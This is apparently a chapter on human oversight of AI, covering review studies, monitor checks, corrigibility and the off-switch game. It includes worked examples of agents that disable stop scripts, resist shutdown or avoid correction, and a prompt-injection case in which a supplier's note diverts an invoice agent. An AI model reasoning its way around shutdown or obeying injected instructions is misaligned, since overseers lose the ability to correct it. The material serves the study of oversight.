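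A checker adds less protection if it fails at the same times as the policy. Suppose a controller that acts every five minutes proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 cycles, or about every three and a half days. A checker that independently misses 1% of these lets one through every 100,000 cycles, or about once a year. But if both programs read the same faulty thermometer, their errors are correlated, like the errors across a thousand decisions described earlier, and the checker may approve every dangerous action that the fault causes.

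Google's cooling controller combines several of these limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions when the model has low confidence in them |
| Two-layer verification | Checks the chosen action in the cloud against the operators' limits, then again at the plant against local limits |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
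| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state if the AI breaches a limit |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Backup rules | Run the plant when AI control ends |
| Human override | Lets operators end AI control at any time and replace any of its actions |

The first safeguard depends on the learned model's estimate of its own uncertainty. The plant's local check doesn't use that estimate, so it can stop a wrong action even when the model's estimated uncertainty is low. Monitoring and failover respond only after a breach has begun. That is reasonable for a temperature that the plant can bring back down, but an agent that has paid a fraudster can't recover the money by switching to a neutral state.

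The backup rules are a good fallback because similar rules ran cooling plants before the AI did. Knight's staff also tried to return to an older version, but that version contained the fault, and nobody had tested Power Peg since 2005. A fallback that people never use can stop working without anyone noticing, so operators need to switch to it occasionally.

Gamble and Gao don't say how much the controller's narrow operating range reduced its energy savings. Subtracting the 30% improvement from the 40% saving in Google's 2016 test wouldn't give a valid figure, because the two results come from different systems and comparisons.

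Google's engineers might not have been able to calculate how much energy the limits kept them from saving either. They could use the networks to predict the savings from the best forbidden setting, but the networks have little or no data from outside the permitted range, so their predictions are least reliable there. A limit can therefore prevent a system from gathering the evidence that would show whether the limit is necessary. Like the oil company, Google had to act to find out, and it planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

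### The case against fully autonomous agents

All these limits depend on someone outside the system setting them and on the system being unable to remove them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to agents that might not meet these conditions. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance, and argue that this freedom could let it override human control.

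Their scale has five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written, and at the third it chooses which function to run and with what inputs. The fourth level is a multi-step agent, which also decides what to do next and when to stop. At these four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can create functions that no developer foresaw.

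Mitchell and colleagues examine how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, change as people give up more control. They expect more risk, partly because errors accumulate. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. Operations that are safe separately can also be harmful in combination. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can bring more benefits, particularly in efficiency and in help for users. However, they find no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms in full autonomy, and they favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

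They also consider the view that fully autonomous systems could compensate for human error and irrationality, or that artificial general intelligence could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that even a general intelligence should remain under some human control.

The claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, and their scale leaves out speed, reversibility and the number of people affected. Knight's router used no learned model and would rank at or below the lowest level, but it lost $460 million because it could trade without a working limit. The level of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to risk when two systems differ in what they can damage.

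PocketOS's agent is also hard to place on the scale. It had written constraints, but Railway's system would carry out any deletion sent with the token. By contrast, an agent that can write any code inside a sealed test environment can do little harm outside it. The argument is most convincing if "constraints" means limits that hold even when the agent tries to exceed them. Whether many coding agents are acceptable could then depend on where their code runs and what checks its commands must pass.

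### When waiting for a person does the damage

Waiting can do more harm than the error it prevents. In the first example, if the loss from waiting rises from 1 to 6, waiting is worth 3.5 and acting now is worth 4.5. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for preventing cascading power failures, in which one failure on the grid sets off others, because people are physically too slow to intervene. Knight's staff had much longer, 45 minutes, and spent that time looking for the cause while the losses grew.

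Mitchell and colleagues give a counterexample from 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the false alarm only by comparing different warning systems.

The human check worked in 1980 because nobody launched an attack while the officers were checking. At Knight, the router kept trading while the staff investigated. In both cases people wanted to understand the problem before doing anything drastic, but this was right only in 1980, when the harmful action was waiting for their approval. If harm continues until someone intervenes, the machine should be able to stop by itself, and people can decide when to restart it.

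An automatic stop is compatible with rejecting fully autonomous agents, since it is a single action that people define in advance. But the case for one counts against the broader idea that people are always safer when they keep more control. Knight's managers kept the decision to disconnect the router for themselves, and an automatic limit would have worked sooner and better.

An automatic stop can also be wrong and cause harm. Suppose each unnecessary halt costs a broker $50,000 in lost business, and 99 halts out of 100 are unnecessary. Those 99 halts would cost about $5 million, which is what Knight lost every 30 seconds on average. The comparison is harder for a power grid, because disconnecting a line to protect the network may cut off a hospital. Engineers have to decide in advance which customers can lose power and for how long, since nobody will have time to choose when the fault occurs.

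## What a human reviewer adds, and what the reviewer misses

Most decisions in a bank, a court or an office leave time for a person to review them, unlike decisions made while a power grid is failing. The reviewer can catch rare mistakes, such as a command that would delete a database, and can improve ordinary decisions, such as which defendants to release before trial. Someone can be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other. Researchers test the first by counting how many dangerous actions people stop, and the second by comparing how often people, machines and the two together get the answer right.

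### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating an industrial plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. But they leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate, and expect the same person to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

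Taking over from an automated system is hard because manual control skills fade without use. When an experienced operator changes a setting, the process moves smoothly to the new level, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. In manually run plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn this, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

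Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer considers more factors than the operator can, and faster, the operator can't verify each decision in time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. A correct decision may look wrong, like BCOOLER's setting for the chiller with the faulty thermometer.

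People miss errors because of inattention, but also because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A loan officer with this bias might notice that an applicant's payslip doesn't match the stated income and approve the loan anyway because the score is high. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. Alarms can help an inattentive reviewer but do little for the loan officer, who has already seen the evidence.

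### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic ran the largest recent test of whether people catch rare errors. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic has since replaced most of these requests with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the test, which compared human approval with auto mode.

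The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never caused anything dangerous to run. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

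Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the human testers would have raised that to 89.6%, or 943 commands. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that got past the software were also harder for people to catch, so the human step added very little.

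People did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline may come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

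In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's single permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the low refusal rate for single requests as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That rate is weak evidence by itself, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The higher rate for plans suggests that people read them more closely, but they may refuse a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found something dangerous. The experiment is more informative than these refusal rates because the right answer was known.

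The test also has clear limits. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at stake, and a developer whose company depends on a database might read more carefully. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to spot than many real errors. Users also start a quarter of their interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off, so in practice there is sometimes no manual review.

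Records from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But this is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

The check did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, describes the check's two stages, a fast filter that flags anything suspicious and a slower stage that reasons about what the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that the engineers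 examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Both accounts recommend that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The earlier one concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reads every request carefully. The experiment shows that the check does better than people who click through requests in the typical way, but it didn't compare the check with a small number of careful reviews.

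### Better prompts catch more, but take longer

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

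A reviewer can miss a danger that comes from the steps before the requested action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

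The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 volunteers, assigned 20 to each version, and had each person judge six harmless requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
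| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, assembled into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last change, from the log to the assembled statement, may have helped, but the adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version.

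Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the share in Anthropic's experiment. But their task was very different. They had only 12 requests to review, half of them unsafe, and reviewing them was their whole job. Anthropic's testers were trying to write software and had no reason to expect a dangerous command. People can evidently find many of these errors when they look for them, but busy users usually don't.

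Better prompts also take time. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours, and a reviewer with other work to do won't spend that long on them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It suggests showing whether an action can be undone, which would at least help people decide which requests to spend 33 seconds on.

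### Human judgement against a formula

Researchers have studied the second job, improving ordinary decisions, for longer. Psychologists distinguish clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in their head, from mechanical prediction, in which a formula combines them. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies that compared the two on questions about human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but they did substantially better in only 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

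Reviews of this research suggest that people are good at gathering information but less good at combining it. A psychiatrist may notice something important in an interview that no form covers, but then give it too much weight with one patient and too little with the next, whereas a formula always gives the same fact the same weight.

Judges seem to have this problem with bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions of which defendants would fail to return to court or commit another crime. Because these outcomes were missing for jailed defendants, the study used differences in leniency between judges, whose cases were assigned almost at random. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, so their outcomes provide some evidence about the strict judge's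 cases.

In a simulation, following the algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to about 42% without increasing crime. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions, they found that judges appeared to base their choice of whom to jail partly on details that didn't help predict a defendant's risk.

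These simulations assume that judges would follow the algorithm. When judges can override an algorithm, the results depend heavily on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and may reject it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and they appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

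A court that stopped judges from overriding the system would probably make better decisions on average, but it would lose the good overrides. It could instead measure how each judge's overrides turn out and allow only judges with a good enough record to make them, although a judge may need many cases before that record reflects skill more than chance.

Evidence that formulas often predict better than people doesn't show that a particular product does. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool that calculates a risk score from more than 130 variables, to assess more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

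### When the person makes the decision better

A person and a machine can correct each other, but together they usually do worse than the better of the two working alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which the combination's average performance was significantly below that standard. Performance fell in tasks where people made decisions and rose in tasks where they created something. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the better of the two, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone.

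A company deciding whether an approval step improves a machine's decisions needs to compare the reviewed decisions with those the machine would make alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a doctor with an AI system can do better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone.

A competent reviewer can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a model gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, a reviewer gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree 260 times, and the model is right in 180 of those. If the reviewer always overrides the model when they disagree, she fixes 80 errors and creates 180, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally harmful, overriding helps only when she is right in more than half of the disagreements she acts on. This gets harder as the model improves, because she is wrong in a larger share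 of the disagreements.

Now suppose that in 50 of those cases she has read a letter that the model never received. In these she is right 98% of the time and the model 60%. If she decides only these 50, she gets 49 right, compared with the model's 30, and the total rises from 900 to 919. Her general accuracy is still lower than the model's, but she knows which cases she has extra information about. The doctor in the earlier example of long-standing patients and strangers was in the same position.

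A reviewer with no extra information can also help if they make mistakes on different cases from the machine. When the two disagree, one of them is wrong, but the review helps only if there is some way to find out which, such as ordering another blood test or calling the applicant's employer.

Vetoes can be worthwhile even when most are mistaken, if letting a dangerous action through does far more harm than refusing a safe one. If a mistaken refusal costs $1 and a dangerous action that gets through costs $100, vetoes save money overall even if 98 out of 100 are mistaken, since the two correct ones save $200 and the others cost $98. A reviewer whose overrides would make bail or lending decisions worse could still be worth having as a guard against rare disasters, provided that he notices them. For routine decisions where both errors matter about equally, the reviewer needs a record of being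 right when he disagrees with the system.

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" partly because it suggests that someone has already checked how the person affects the decision. They advise asking what that effect is and what evidence supports it. Governments and companies also involve people for other reasons, including to meet legal duties and to have someone answer for mistakes, but these don't make a decision more accurate.

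### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and Ghosh, who opposed fully autonomous agents in 2025, argue jointly with Passi that reviewing an AI agent gradually damages the abilities that review depends on. An agent's user must do their own work while also supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

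According to Mitchell and colleagues, people who practice less also lose the skills they would need to do better. Developers who supervise coding agents have become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", in the words of one study they cite. Mitchell and colleagues expect beginners to be worse off than experts, because someone who learns a job with an agent may never acquire the knowledge needed to correct it. Bainbridge had a similar worry in 1983, when former manual operators were supervising the first automated plants with skills that the next generation couldn't be expected to have.

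The evidence that people get worse at catching errors after working with AI agents is still weak, and much of it comes from developers' own reports. A study that measured brain activity found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show whether they would miss more errors in someone else's essay, let alone in code. Stronger evidence would come from testing how well the same people work without an agent, before and after months of using one. Older findings on vigilance and unused skills still make the decline plausible.

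Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use approvals in training as a sign that an agent did well. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to write more of them, which makes careful review less likely. This resembles the experiments in which language models learned to please simulated users, but nobody has shown that it happens with reviewers of agents. One precaution is to use approvals for training only if a separate check confirms that the approved action was right.

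They propose remedies of six kinds:

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's answer, or answers a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" |
| Choosing what needs review | The agent may do some things without asking, presents related changes together, and sends work through automatic checks first |
| Measuring the review | The organisation tracks how long reviews take and how often people disagree, and plants known errors |
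| Training | People regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts |
| Roles | Reviewers know the subject, don't benefit from approving, and have no output target that rewards speed |

Having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's decision addresses anchoring directly, but it duplicates much of the work, so it suits only a few important decisions. Timing reviewers is easy but can backfire. Staff who know that short reviews look bad may leave the window open while they do something else, and managers may use the data to judge their productivity. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both risks.

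Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree in part, but point out that no interface can fix an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of subject knowledge. The third is that well-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that the usual way of aligning them relies on ratings from the same fallible people.

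The reply to the first objection is only partly convincing, because people may adapt by changing what they supervise, for example by reading plans and leaving individual commands to software. But then they get even less practice with the details. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

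### Reviewing plans

Approving a plan once is less tedious than approving every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that ask users to approve a plan, and finds that plans give users more information than the single line of code in most approval requests. Users refuse 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that people do review them.

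Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding about the goal, but the plan shows only what the agent intends to do at the start. No sensible plan for the invoice task would have included sending raw data to the auditor, because the agent got that instruction from a supplier's note halfway through. The PocketOS agent came across its credential problem during a routine task, so its database deletion was unlikely to appear in any plan. A separate check is needed to see whether the agent keeps to the plan.

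### Asking less often

People can instead set rules in advance, or software can decide which actions to show them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared these approaches with approving every action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

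Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked, on average, 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, and 53.9% of the seven were blocked. Participants in a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and blocked only about 40% of the seven.

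In the second group, the model correctly referred all seven excessive actions, so every one that went ahead did so because a person approved it. Cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 didn't make people more careful, although a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter. In the third group, 81% of the rules were "ask", so the rules settled few decisions in advance. People then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control.

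Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people let the assistant call the airport and confirm the flight, which it had not been asked to do but many travellers would welcome. Still, the experiment weakens the case for having software flag risky actions and people decide whether to allow them. Auto mode is safer in this respect because it normally blocks a flagged action and makes the agent look for another way. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

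### Automatic checks and samples

An automatic check doesn't get tired, and engineers can limit what influences it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its check so that they can't lead it to approve a dangerous action. A human reviewer could take a similar precaution by reading the action before the explanation. Developers can also improve a check by having outsiders attack it repeatedly. After two weeks of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of attacks that Anthropic's check missed fell from 12% to 7%.

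If a language model that checks an autonomous system's actions has a blind spot, it will miss the same kind of action for every user. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening. Somebody therefore has to review the checking model's decisions too.

When reviewers cannot check every decision, they can check a sample. Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 decisions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the staff have time for 100 careful reviews. If they choose cases at random, they will find about one error a day. If they review the 100 cases that an automatic check rates as riskiest, and 40 of those are wrong, they will find 40. But they will miss any errors that the check rates as safe, which only a random sample can find. Reviewing the 80 riskiest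 cases and 20 chosen at random would still find most of those 40 errors and, over a month, provide 600 random cases for estimating how many errors get past the check.

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards can't stop a payment that has already gone out. It suits decisions that the company can correct, or repeated ones where finding one fault prevents many later faults.

The company should also test its reviewers, because a low refusal rate could mean either that they are careless or that they see few errors. It can plant known mistakes and count how many they catch. If a reviewer catches 7 of 50, her estimated catch rate is 14%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that she misses most errors. She may need a break, better information or reassignment.

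Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors could have the same effect if reviewers believed the system had made them. The company can reduce this risk by telling staff that tests occur and by identifying each planted error as soon as the reviewer responds. It also has to make sure that a planted payment can't go out even if the reviewer approves it, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

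## Whether a system will accept being stopped or corrected

A reviewer's refusal protects people only if the system obeys it. Claude Code waits for the reviewer's answer because the software around the model won't run the command without one. But a system that plans ahead and can affect its own controls may plan around a stop button as it would any other obstacle.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a data transfer and predicts a 20% chance that an operator will run a script to stop it first. If it leaves the script alone, its expected score is 80. If it disables the script, it loses one point for the effort, but its expected score rises to 99. Researchers often quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line on this, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can have a reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody programmed it with an instinct for survival.

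The cooling controller BCOOLER cannot prevent itself from being switched off, because none of the settings it chooses affects its off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) agree in *Corrigibility* that simple agents are easy to stop. They see the problem starting when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the shutdown button, or building another agent that has no button.

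### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Corrigibility therefore covers changing a system's goals as well as stopping it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) likewise count the ability to reset goals as part of being in control.

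To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues study only the stop button. They want an objective that meets five requirements:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
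5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

An obvious way to try to make an agent accept shutdown is to give it a fixed reward, c, for shutting down when operators press a stop button. Suppose a normal run is worth 10 and operators press the button half the time. The agent then expects 5 + 0.5c. If it can cut the chance of a press to 10% by doing something that also reduces the value of a normal run to 9, it expects 8.1 + 0.1c, which is better whenever c is below 7.75. If it can instead raise the chance of a press to 90% with the same reduction in value, it expects 0.9 + 0.9c, which is better whenever c is above 10.25. If the agent can't reach the button, a reward that high could lead it to do harm on purpose so that somebody presses the button.

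Setting c to 10 removes both incentives, because the agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. This is called utility indifference. The range of safe values narrows as the agent loses less utility by using the tricks, and if it loses none, only exactly 10 works. An indifferent agent also has no particular reason to keep the button working, so it may not repair a broken one.

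Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a reason to influence its programmers and would search for ways to do this that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They found no objective that met all five requirements.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can therefore learn something about her wishes from her decision to switch it off, but not from a lightning strike that cuts its power.

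The agent has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose an agent believes an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits for her decision and she is rational, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore does better by not disabling its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

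Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

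An overcautious reviewer gives this agent a reason to bypass the switch, but an inattentive one does not. If the reviewer blocks everything, waiting is worth 0, while acting alone is worth 2. If he approves everything, waiting is also worth 2. Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, would make waiting worth about 2.5 if they never blocked a good action, even though reviewers this inattentive protect people very little.

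### What happens as the system becomes certain

A system that learns what people want becomes more confident over time, and its reason to wait shrinks. The same calculation with higher probabilities gives:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Waiting is better if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
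| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent waits only for a person who makes mistakes less often than it expects to. When it is 99% sure it is right, even a person who never makes mistakes would raise the expected value by only 0.1, so the agent would act alone if the delay lowered that value by 0.2.

Certainty also changes how the agent interprets a stop. Suppose the agent knows that the person errs 5% of the time, and she presses the button. If it was 60% sure that the action was good, the press raises its estimate that the action is bad from 40% to 93%. If it was 99.9% sure, the press raises that estimate from 0.1% to only about 2%, so the agent concludes that she almost certainly made a mistake.

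This does no harm if the system has learned correctly, since she has probably made a mistake. But a learning system can become certain of something false. The lender in the earlier example never corrected its estimate for self-employed applicants, because refusing them left it without the evidence it needed. The right answer may also be missing from the possibilities a system considers. A travel assistant that assumes every customer wants either the cheapest or the fastest flight will become sure of one or the other, even about a customer who mainly wants to avoid a particular airport. And a system that influences its users, like the one that converted Bob to conspiracy theories, can change them to fit its model of them.

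An agent that has learned everything it can about what people want has no further reason to defer to them. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. It can begin earlier if the agent foresees that it will learn more by staying on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised a version of this problem themselves. If the agent can get the same information about what people want from another source, it may prefer to disable its off switch and learn before deciding.

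Defenders of the approach reply that an agent will refuse a stop only when continuing really is better for people, provided that it reasons well and the possibilities it considers include the truth. If it refuses wrongly, they blame a bad model rather than updating. They are right about the cause, but people most need to be able to stop a system when its model is bad.

### When the objective contains an error

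Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this objection using an example of a simple programming mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the agent calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

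If θ is 1, the faulty agent values the risky action at 54. Even if it learns from the person's orders that θ is 1, this only makes the action look better, so it carries on when she tells it to shut down. This happens in 5% of cases and loses 50 each time, or 2.5 on average across all cases. The other 95% of cases gain at most 2 each, which can't make up for the loss, so the person would do better not to use the agent.

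Suppose the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action first and the shutdown afterwards. This earns 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can take a route where the shutdown command is never available, the loss returns.

Carey then tries adjusting the reward for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working agent shut down, so it achieves nothing. Utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, for instance because the agent can use the button's computing resources for something else.

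Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system has large errors. The local safety check at Google's cooling plants is similar in that it doesn't rely on the learned model. A shutdown module reduces the problem but doesn't fully solve it, because the agent must still have no reason to remove or damage the module.

### When the system knows something the person doesn't

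The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a perfectly rational person and a shared goal. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

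| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, the average value of letting the agent run is −1, so she switches it off. On version 2.0, the average is +2, so she lets it run. The overall value is 1.

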